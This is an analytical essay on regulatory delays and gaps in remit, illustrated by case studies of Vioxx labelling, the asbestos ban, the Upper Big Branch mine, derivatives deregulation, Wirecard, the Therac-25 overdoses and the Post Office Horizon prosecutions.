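The FDA asked Congress for the power to write warning labels in March 2005, as CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power* reported. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave it a similar power. When the FDA learns of a new risk that it thinks belongs on the label, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. If they disagree, they normally have 30 days to discuss it. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply or a shorter time to appeal. A company that refuses to comply faces fines. The process takes about 90 days in total, compared with 14 months for the Vioxx label.

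The Act also let the FDA require studies and trials after approval when it has a safety concern, and set conditions on a drug's use, such as training for prescribers. The power to require trials would have removed the legal doubt about demanding a heart trial in 2001, but keeping arthritis patients on a placebo would still have been difficult.

The 90 days begin only when the FDA decides it has new safety information. In the Vioxx case, 11 months passed between Merck's announcement of VIGOR and the advisory committee's meeting, and the new timetable would not have shortened that period.

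### Asbestos and the burden of proof

A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, and since the thalidomide disaster it has also had to show that the product works. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical already on the market was dangerous enough to restrict.

The EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. It reviewed more than a hundred studies, held weeks of hearings and, in July 1989, announced that it would ban almost all products containing asbestos in stages over seven years. The announcement came 91 years after the first clear warning recorded in the European Environment Agency's history of asbestos. The EPA estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later.

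Manufacturers sued. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos could cause cancer and that the EPA had reason to regulate it. They objected to how the agency had justified a ban. The 1976 Act told the EPA to protect the public adequately from an unreasonable risk using the "least burdensome" requirements, and it listed possible measures, from warning labels through limits on use to a complete ban. The court read this as a sequence of steps:

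1. Start with the mildest measure and estimate the risk that would remain, with the costs and benefits.
2. If the remaining risk is still unreasonable, do the same for the next measure up.
3. Choose a ban only after showing that no milder measure would be enough.
4. Where companies offer credible evidence that a substitute is dangerous, count that danger too.

The EPA had compared a ban mainly with taking no further action. It had rejected labels and controlled use without working out the costs and benefits of each. The court also required "substantial evidence" for the agency's conclusions, a stricter standard of review than applies to most federal rules.

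If a substance goes into 30 kinds of product and the law offers seven kinds of measure, meeting the court's demands for a ban on all 30 could take up to 210 comparisons, each open to challenge. That count doesn't include studying the substitutes. The agency has to supply the proof, even though the companies know most about the costs and the products.

Even so, some of the criticism was fair. For one group of products that included pipe and shingles, the EPA itself estimated that a ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives. The agency also introduced an important method of estimating exposure after its hearings closed, so companies had no proper chance to question it. The EPA's case was strongest for brakes, but it had not addressed evidence that cars with substitute brakes might crash more often. A ban that prevents cancers among mechanics could do more harm than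 good if it causes more deaths on the road, and a regulator should have to check for that.

The court could have sent the rule back for better analysis and left at least part of it in force in the meantime. Instead it kept the ban only for new uses and for a few products that manufacturers had already stopped making. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and the EPA did not try again with a narrower ban on the products where its evidence was strongest. The agency issued no further ban on an existing chemical under that part of the Act until Congress changed the law. The judgment made a second attempt difficult but not impossible, so part of the delay that followed was the EPA's own choice.

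Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA now decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must restrict the chemical, and it considers cost only when choosing the restrictions. The Act also set deadlines of roughly three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to issue a rule, with limited extensions. Courts still require the agency to support its rules with substantial evidence.

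The EPA included asbestos among the first ten chemicals it chose for evaluation in 2016, and in March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported. So even under the easier test, the rule took more than seven years. It also takes effect slowly. It allowed six months for most asbestos brakes and linings, two years for most sheet gaskets, and up to 12 years for some of the plants that make chlorine with asbestos filters. It does not require the removal of asbestos from old buildings.

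Companies challenged the 2024 ban in the same appeals court that had struck down the 1989 ban. In June 2025 the EPA told the court it wanted to reconsider parts of the rule, but in July it said it would keep the rule. The deadlines therefore still applied. Most asbestos sheet gaskets were to be phased out by the end of May 2026, and the last chlorine plants had to stop using asbestos in 2036. The lawsuit was still open in July, and the court had not yet decided whether to uphold the ban.

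Lawsuits and other regulations drove American companies away from asbestos, and use fell from about 55,000 tonnes in 1989 to about 13,000 in 2001 and roughly 1,000 in 2010. The 33 years between the judgment and the new rule therefore can't all be counted as years of preventable deaths at the earlier rate. The EPA estimated in 1989 that the ban would save about 15 lives a year, but that figure left out benefits the agency could not measure, so the true number may have been considerably higher. Most of the Americans who died of asbestos disease in those decades had breathed the fibres before 1989, so a ban that year could not have saved them.

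### Upper Big Branch and the contested citations

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Investigators concluded that a small amount of methane had ignited where a machine was cutting coal, and that coal dust lying in the tunnels had spread the explosion through the mine. Mines normally prevent this by covering coal dust with crushed limestone, which does not burn.

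The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, knew that the mine had serious problems. Its inspectors issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009. In 48 cases, nearly 19 times the national rate, they ordered miners out of part of the mine because of serious violations that the operator knew or should have known about. Each order ended once the company fixed the particular problem.

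Congress had created a tougher sanction for this situation in 1977, after two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky. If a mine shows a "pattern of violations", MSHA sends it a notice. If, within 90 days, inspectors find another violation that could contribute significantly to a hazard, they must order miners out of the affected area. Every later violation of that kind leads to another order, until an inspection of the entire mine finds none. An operator under this sanction can no longer deal with each citation separately by paying a fine. Yet in more than 30 years, MSHA had never successfully imposed the sanction on any mine.

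The main reason was a regulation that MSHA itself adopted in 1990. Under it, MSHA counted only violations that were final, meaning the operator had accepted them or lost its appeal. MSHA also promised to warn an operator about a *potential* pattern first and give it time to improve.

An operator could therefore delay the sanction by appealing. Suppose 20 final violations in a year trigger a review, and a mine receives 30. If the operator contests half of them and the appeals take two years, only 15 count that year and the mine avoids review, even if the operator eventually loses every appeal. After Congress raised fines in 2006, operators contested many more citations, partly to avoid the larger fines. By early 2010 the commission that hears these appeals had a backlog of about 16,000 cases.

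Upper Big Branch had received a warning of a potential pattern in December 2007. It reduced its rate of serious violations enough to avoid the sanction, but the rate later rose again. The mine should have received a second warning in the autumn of 2009, but MSHA's screening program left out some of the mine's violations, and nobody noticed the error until after the explosion. The Labor Department's inspector general also found that MSHA had limited how many mines it would consider for the sanction because it was short of staff.

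It is uncertain whether the sanction would have prevented the explosion. A correct computer program would have produced only another warning in October 2009, and the mine might have improved for a few months, as it had before. If MSHA had also been able to count contested violations and skip the warning, it could have applied the sanction well before April 2010. Inspectors would still have had to find the dust, and according to MSHA's internal review, they had missed serious problems with it. An independent panel reviewing the agency's work concluded in 2012 that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. That conclusion seems about right, but it covers enforcement as a whole, and the appeals were only part of what went wrong.

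The law also allowed MSHA to ask a federal judge to halt dangerous work at a mine with a continuing pattern of violations. MSHA first used this power in late 2010, against a different Massey mine. Some proposals for AI would take the same approach.

#### Whether the 2013 rule worked

MSHA proposed a new regulation in February 2011 and issued it in January 2013. The agency now counts violations that operators are still contesting, and it no longer sends the preliminary warning. It reviews mines' records at least once a year, and operators can check their own numbers online. An operator that has agreed on a credible improvement plan with MSHA can ask the agency to consider it. The statute had never required MSHA to wait for appeals, so the change did not need Congress to act.

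The evidence on results is encouraging but weak. According to MSHA, its screening identified about 50 mines as possible repeat offenders in 2010 and around a dozen in 2014. Much of that drop came before the rule took effect in March 2013, while MSHA was already carrying out surprise inspections at troubled mines. The count also depends on how many citations inspectors write. Coal mining deaths fell from 20 in 2013 to 8 in 2016, but coal employment fell by about a third in that time, and a single accident can change totals this small.

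A separate reform makes the effect of the 2013 rule harder to isolate. From 2010, companies listed on American stock exchanges had to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. In a 2017 paper, Hans Christensen and other accounting researchers compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners the law didn't cover, and found that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. The 2013 rule has no such comparison group because it applied to every mine at once. A better test would compare mines just above the screening threshold with mines just below it, but so few mines are near the threshold that the result might still be unclear.

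The sanction also does not make a mine safe by itself. MSHA applied it to the Brody No. 1 mine in West Virginia in October 2013. The following May, while the mine was still under the sanction, coal burst from the walls and killed two miners.

### What the hurdles protect

These procedures can protect companies and their customers from regulators' mistakes. An inspector can misread a gas meter, and an agency can ban a useful product over one unlucky trial. If a regulator wrongly halts a mine's production for a month, the mine may lay people off. Galson told the House Committee on Government Reform that some patients had complained that only Vioxx or Bextra, another COX-2 drug, worked for them. In February 2005, after the withdrawal, a narrow majority of an FDA panel still favoured letting Vioxx return. Ten of the 32 members had recently consulted for drug companies, and without their votes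 the result would have been 14 to 8 against.

American courts' standard test for weighing such interests comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case. Courts consider what a person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what burden that safeguard would place on the government and the public. Under this test, a hearing can sometimes come after the decision. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to surface mines and allowed inspectors to halt dangerous work at once, because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

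The Constitution did not require MSHA to wait for every appeal before acting on a pattern, and a mistake was less likely than operators suggested. A pattern depends on many citations, and if judges eventually overturned 15% of a mine's 60 serious violations, 51 would remain. Contested citations matter most when a mine is close to the threshold, and MSHA could ask for quick hearings in those cases. The delay mostly protected operators from a mistake that would rarely have changed the outcome.

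Some of the requirements the EPA had to meet before banning asbestos products are easier to defend. Requiring it to study substitute brakes protected drivers as well as manufacturers, and requiring it to disclose its methods before the hearings closed made errors easier to find. The requirement to assess every milder measure for every product before banning any product is much harder to justify, because it protected manufacturers of the most dangerous products as much as those with a good case against a ban.

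Negotiating the Vioxx label did little to make it more accurate. The two sides could reasonably disagree about why patients in the VIGOR trial had more heart attacks on rofecoxib, but neither disputed the numbers, and the label could have reported them in 2001 while the argument continued. Galson told the committee that the FDA would in future publish such information during negotiations. The company could then still argue its case, but doctors would not have to wait for the outcome.

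Sometimes the delay comes more from a lack of money than from the right to a hearing. The mine operators' appeals took years largely because the commission had too few judges for its caseload. Congress could shorten that wait without taking away anyone's hearing, and in July 2010, less than four months after the explosion, it voted extra money to reduce the backlog.

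## Failures outside any regulator's remit

MSHA could send inspectors into Upper Big Branch and the EPA could propose a ban on asbestos, though both cases then moved slowly. A regulator whose remit doesn't cover a hazard can't take those first steps, even if its staff understand the danger. Such gaps arise when lawmakers never give anyone power over an activity, take away a power that a regulator already has, or split power among several bodies so that each can expect another to act. American finance before the 2008 crisis had gaps of the first two kinds, and power over Wirecard, a German payments company, was split.

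### How Congress withdrew power over derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or the price of oil. Two parties agree over-the-counter derivatives privately instead of trading them on an exchange.

The interest rate swap is a common kind of derivative. A company with a $10 million loan at a variable rate might agree to pay a bank a fixed 5% on $10 million and receive the variable rate. If the variable rate rises to 6%, the bank owes the company $100,000 a year, which covers the company's interest above 5%. The company and the bank never exchange the $10 million, which is called the notional value.

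The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures, which are standardised contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. In 1993 the CFTC exempted individually negotiated swaps between banks, companies and similar parties from that requirement and most of its other rules, but kept its power to act against fraud and manipulation.

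In May 1998 the CFTC, then under Brooksley Born, asked whether the exemption still suited the market in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which requests comments before any rule is proposed. The notional value of common interest rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Congressional auditors had found 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, 209 of which involved concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts.

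The release contained 75 numbered questions. The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital against losses, keep records, report to regulators and warn customers about risks. It asked about clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if either one defaults. It also asked whether the industry could regulate itself and whether the exemption should be broader. The existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would apply only to contracts made later. One commissioner, Barbara Holum, still dissented. She supported a review but thought many of the questions went beyond a review.

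Three more powerful officials objected the same day: Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a joint statement from the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998), they expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, and warned of greater legal uncertainty.

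Their legal argument was roughly that if the CFTC began to regulate swaps, a company that had lost money on one could claim it had been an illegal futures contract all along and refuse to pay. The CFTC could impose its rules on swaps only if swaps were futures or commodity options, as the SEC told Congress. A futures contract agreed off an exchange was illegal unless it was exempt, and a court might refuse to enforce it.

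The worry had some basis. The 1993 exemption left in place a provision that restricted or banned some futures on securities, so swaps tied to shares were less legally secure than others. But the doubts began before the release. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* points out that swaps had become more standardised by the mid-1990s, which made it less clear that the exemption covered them. Congress could have declared existing swaps enforceable and still left the CFTC free to write rules for later ones.

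Opponents also argued that new rules would drive business abroad, particularly to London, and Greenspan told Congress that professionals trading privately did not need this kind of regulation. InvestmentNews reported that Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, complained that the CFTC had less expertise in finance than the three agencies opposing it. Those agencies proposed a law to restrain the CFTC. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Born (1998) objected that the House bill would stop her agency from acting even in a market emergency. The U.S. Treasury told the House that it had negotiated compromise wording with the industry, parts of which had wanted a broader law.

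In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to put in $3.6 billion. The near-collapse strengthened Born's case for at least finding out who owed what to whom, but in October Congress passed a moratorium that barred the CFTC from issuing new swap rules until the end of March 1999. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked Rubin for a study. At a later Senate hearing, one of them cited the hedge fund's troubles and Born's release as background to the request.

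Born left in 1999, and that November a working group of the four agencies, including the CFTC under a new chairman, unanimously recommended excluding most of these contracts from the CFTC's remit. Congress largely followed that recommendation in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The Act also barred the SEC from regulating swaps tied to securities, except to police fraud and similar abuses, and overrode state gambling laws that might have made some swaps unenforceable.

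A CFTC table, using figures from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the notional value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide at $111 trillion in 2001 and $598 trillion in 2008. The money at risk was much smaller. The CFTC's 1998 release cited an estimate that the contracts' market value was about 3% of their notional value. Most of the total was in interest rate contracts, which did not bring down the insurer AIG.

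### AIG and the argument over what caused the crisis

AIG sold credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults or a bond loses value. Banks bought them to protect against losses on mortgage-backed securities. Unlike ordinary insurance, the swaps did not require AIG to set aside reserves. When the securities fell in price and AIG's own credit rating dropped, its customers demanded cash that it did not have. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion emergency loan to AIG.

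Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis, and in 2011 its majority called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". According to Insurance Journal (2011), the majority also found that the deregulation had barred state regulators from regulating AIG's credit default swaps, even though the swaps resembled insurance. Born (2013) later endorsed the commission's view that deregulation had left the financial system fragile, but she had been one of its ten members, so her endorsement is not independent support.

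Three of the four dissenting commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), listed ten essential causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, beginning with cheap credit and a housing bubble. They argued that derivatives unrelated to credit had played no meaningful part. But they accepted that AIG's credit default swaps mattered, because officials feared that an AIG default would bring down the firms that had bought protection from it.

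Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, went further, arguing that there would have been no crisis without government housing policy, which he held responsible for 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, about half of all American mortgages. He considered AIG an outlier and said nobody had shown that credit default swaps spread losses from firm to firm. His best evidence is that the commission found no indication that Lehman Brothers, a major derivatives dealer, had caused significant losses at any other firm by failing to meet its derivatives obligations.

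AIG can't provide the same test, because the government paid its debts. AIG was unusual, but it could still do harm because so many large banks depended on it. Wallison's explanation also has a weakness, because Britain, Spain and Ireland had housing bubbles without American housing policy. Wallison replied that the losses on housing abroad were small, but banks failed or needed rescue in all three countries. Hennessey and colleagues' account fits this evidence better. Housing and credit seem to have been the main causes of the crisis, and unregulated swaps made it worse.

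The CFTC might well not have restrained AIG even if Congress had left its powers alone. In 1998 the agency was only asking questions, and it wrote that capital requirements for dealers "may be unnecessary". Credit default swaps were then a small market, and AIG sold most of its riskiest ones years later. The agency would more likely have required firms to report large positions. Those reports might have shown regulators how much AIG had promised to pay, but a regulator would still have had to act on them. AIG already had a federal supervisor for the whole group, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the commission considered weak and which AIG had in effect chosen.

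### A power Congress never granted

The majority of the commissioners wrote that the SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital. Hennessey and colleagues replied that the SEC supervised the banks under a voluntary programme, so "no regulator could force these firms to strengthen their capital or liquidity buffers".

The law supports the dissenters' view, because Congress had given the SEC power over the banks' brokerage businesses but not over their parent companies. From 2004 the largest banks agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group, partly because European rules required them to have a group-wide supervisor. A bank could leave the programme, but the SEC had some influence because a bank that left would have lost more favourable capital rules. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme in September 2008 and concluded that voluntary regulation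 did not work.

More authority might not have saved these banks. Wachovia, a commercial bank, answered to three federal regulators with full legal powers and still nearly failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system. It wrote that they had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, and that they could have sought the authority they lacked. That criticism is fair to make of the SEC, but it poorly describes the CFTC, which lost its authority after asking how to use it.

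### Wirecard and the power nobody held alone

Wirecard processed card payments and joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. It reported that much of its profit came from countries where it had no licence of its own. It said that partner companies there handled the payments and owed it commission, and that trustees held the money in bank accounts. Its insolvency administrator later concluded that this business had never existed.

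The Financial Times began to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in February 2016 short sellers accused the company of fraud and money laundering in a published report. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and so has a reason both to look for fraud and to exaggerate it. In January 2019 the newspaper reported a whistleblower's evidence of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office.

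Several German bodies could have followed up, but each had a limited role. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent company as a technology firm outside banking supervision. A private panel known as FREP checked listed companies' accounts, and BaFin could take over a check only in certain cases, such as when it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how this arrangement had worked.

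| Body | What it could do | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| BaFin's banking supervisors | Inspect Wirecard's bank | They did not count the parent company as a financial firm |
| FREP | Check the parent company's accounts | It could not order a forensic investigation |
| BaFin's accounting team | Take over a check from FREP | It needed substantial doubts about FREP's work |
| Audit regulator | Investigate Wirecard's auditor | It could not share its conclusions about the auditor with BaFin or FREP |
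| Public prosecutors | Carry out a full forensic investigation | They relied on BaFin and FREP to report suspicions |

These limits reinforced each other. BaFin and FREP had to tell prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they believed this required strong evidence, which ESMA thought they might not have had the power to collect. ESMA did not check whether German law required that much evidence. BaFin also knew too little about FREP's work to judge properly whether it was doubtful, partly because it had not asked for more detail. The two bodies disagreed about what each should do when they suspected fraud. BaFin considered the district government of Lower Bavaria responsible for policing money laundering at the parent company, but the district government denied it.

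BaFin's one power over the parent company was regulating trading in its shares. On 18 February 2019 it banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months, the first time it had imposed such a ban for a single company. BaFin said it feared for confidence in the market, and prosecutors had passed on a tip about a coming attack by short sellers. ESMA endorsed the ban at the time. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists, which prosecutors later dropped. Investors could reasonably take these actions as a sign that the regulator believed Wirecard, and the company raised €1.4 billion from bond investors later that year.

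BaFin responded to the newspaper's reporting by taking legal action against the newspaper and, in February 2019, by asking FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The investor association BETTER FINANCE (2020) was therefore not quite right to describe the legal action as BaFin's only apparent reaction. But neither body extended the examination to the suspicious partner business until October 2019, although the press had raised serious allegations about it early that year. FREP had also missed warnings in the international press between 2016 and 2018. BaFin's accounting team did not know about some relevant articles, including some that were followed by a sharp fall in Wirecard's share price.

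On 18 June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, told BaFin that documents confirming €1.9 billion in trust accounts were false, and BaFin notified prosecutors that day. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the money was missing and filed for insolvency three days later. The money was supposedly in two Philippine banks, and a simple check with them had been decisive, because both said that Wirecard was not a customer.

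ESMA's review is useful on the handling of the accounts but covers little else. It left out the short-selling ban, which ESMA itself had supported. Sven Giegold, a German member of the European Parliament, also complained about the review's narrow framework in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin* (2020). The review did find that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded in Wirecard shares, and that BaFin did not know what shares its employees held.

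In 2021 Germany passed a law that restricted share trading by BaFin's staff and transferred FREP's work to BaFin from January 2022. BaFin also gained powers to question auditors and other outsiders and, with a judge's approval, to search premises. These powers would have made it much easier to check the Philippine accounts, but BaFin might still not have used them in early 2019, when it seemed to suspect Wirecard's critics more than Wirecard.

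### Repairing the three kinds of gap

A split remit is probably the easiest gap to repair, because the powers mostly exist already. Lawmakers can make one body responsible and let the others share what they know with it. Clear responsibility is not enough by itself, though, since the SEC had it and still missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years.

Restoring a withdrawn power is harder, because lawmakers have to reverse a deliberate decision that an industry has come to depend on. Congress did this for derivatives only after ten years and a financial crisis, when the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 divided authority over swaps between the CFTC and the SEC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, the Act sought to model the swaps market on the regulated futures exchanges, and it required many swaps to go through clearing houses,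 which the CFTC had asked about under Born in 1998.

No regulator has ever had the power to act on some failures, such as AI incidents that no reporting law covers. Lawmakers can't easily list every future hazard, but they can let an official body extend a regulator's remit when a new danger appears. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, lets a council of financial regulators place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision. The council did this to the insurer AIG in 2013 and released it in 2017. It also chose MetLife, another insurer, in 2014, but MetLife sued, and a judge overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what supervision would cost the company.

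## Operators that controlled the evidence

A regulator with a clear remit still needs evidence of a fault, and the operator often holds most of it. The company or agency that runs a system usually keeps the logs, employs the people who can read them and answers the complaints. If it tells each person who complains that nobody else has had the problem, they can't easily check whether that is true.

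Software makes the difficulty worse. Investigators could examine a DC-10's broken door, but a program that fails for a second may work perfectly when an engineer tests it the next day, and the only trace may be in the operator's records. This is partly why a Canadian radiation machine, the accounting software in British post offices, and an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments went on harming people.

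### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. It could aim a beam of electrons at shallow tumours or use the beam to make X-rays for deeper ones. To make X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the stronger beam came on without the target and filter in its path, the patient would receive a huge dose of radiation.

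AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis of the machine excluded programming errors because AECL assumed that testing had already reduced them.

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

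| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | What AECL told the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | The error that the physicist suspected was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | A switch had probably failed |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | The machine could not have caused the injury, and there had apparently been no others like it |
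| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | It knew of no overdoses, and the hospital might have an electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | It confirmed the fault after hospital staff showed how to reproduce it |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | It found a second software fault |

The first patient felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Its engineers told him three days later that it could not. The hospital had no printout of the treatment because the printout feature was turned off. The patient sued in November 1985.

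At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept doing so until the machine shut down completely. AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position. After modifying the machines, it told hospitals that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But it told the FDA, which regulates medical devices, that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Its letter to American hospitals asked them to check the turntable by eye and did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

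Staff at Yakima then noticed a striped burn on a patient's hip. They considered the slots in the machine's trays as a possible cause, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL answered their letter with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be responsible. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown, and its physicist later explained that staff had trusted the claim that the machine's safety had been improved.

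The assurance that there had been no similar injuries was especially damaging because several weak warnings together can be strong evidence. Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance that a machine has a dangerous fault, and an unexplained burn is ten times as likely if it does. One burn raises the chance to about 9%, so staff may still think a heating pad is the more likely cause. Three independent burns at different hospitals raise it to about 91%. By February 1986 AECL had received complaints from three hospitals, but the staff at Yakima knew only about their own patient.

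AECL may not have meant to deceive them. FDA investigators noted that the company had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents, so the employee who wrote to Yakima may not have known about Georgia. Poor record-keeping is a less convincing excuse for leaving out Hamilton, since AECL had recalled the machines because of the accident there.

#### How the hospital in Tyler found the fault

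In March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. She went back, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and displayed a dose much lower than prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The first burst had felt like hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him. He died five months later.

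Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error. An outside engineering firm found no electrical fault, so the hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the message appeared again when the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the overdose happened only when she edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, and Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

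The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two tasks that run at once. One part of the program set the beam's strength and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. It was supposed to check for changes during that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons within the eight seconds, another part of the program moved the turntable into position for electrons, but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The radiation was too intense for the dose sensors to measure, so they showed a low dose.

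#### Why the FDA depended on AECL

The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. At the time, the law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The FDA had not examined the Therac-25 in depth before it went on sale, because AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

In a letter on 15 April, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and required AECL to submit a corrective action plan for approval. Hospitals could continue treating patients in the meantime.

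AECL wrote the correction plan, described the software and carried out the tests. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied in September that it had no single plan. Late in the process, an FDA reviewer noticed test results that seemed to show the correction had not worked. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form wrongly and that its quality assurance manager had checked the machine himself. By then the FDA had forced AECL to make many improvements, but it still relied on AECL for much of the evidence that they worked.

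In January 1987, before AECL had installed the changes planned after Tyler, the second Yakima accident revealed a different fault. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a stored number and checked the turntable unless the number was zero. The number could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. An AECL manager said the planned changes would have prevented the overdose.

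An FDA official then wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. On 10 February the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and Canada's regulator did the same. The restriction lasted until August.

### Post Office Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. Most branches are run by subpostmasters, who are self-employed. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If a bug recorded a customer's £1,000 deposit twice, the branch would seem to be £1,000 short.

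The Post Office treated subpostmasters as liable for these shortfalls. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Subpostmasters could print reports from their own terminals but could not see the error logs at Fujitsu. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, has said that a £2,000 shortfall doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions to correct it. She and many others recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems.

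#### How the Post Office prosecuted its own subpostmasters

Anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office used this right to bring hundreds. In these cases, it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. A prosecutor must give the defence any evidence that might help it, so the Post Office was responsible for disclosing faults in Horizon, a system it needed people to trust.

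A change in the law made those faults harder to raise. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought this requirement served little purpose because most computer errors were either obvious or came from wrong data. Parliament repealed it, and courts again presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster therefore had to raise doubt about Horizon without seeing the records most likely to support it. A request for everything about Horizon's errors could seem speculative, and subpostmasters could not make a more precise request without knowing which errors to ask about.

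A generally reliable system can still lead investigators to accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose that in one year a bug creates false shortfalls at 100 of 10,000 branches, and subpostmasters steal from 50 others. If investigators look only at branches with shortfalls, two-thirds of their suspects will be innocent, even though the software was right about 99% of branches. Under the presumption, a computer's usual reliability counts as evidence about a case that investigators chose because something had gone wrong.

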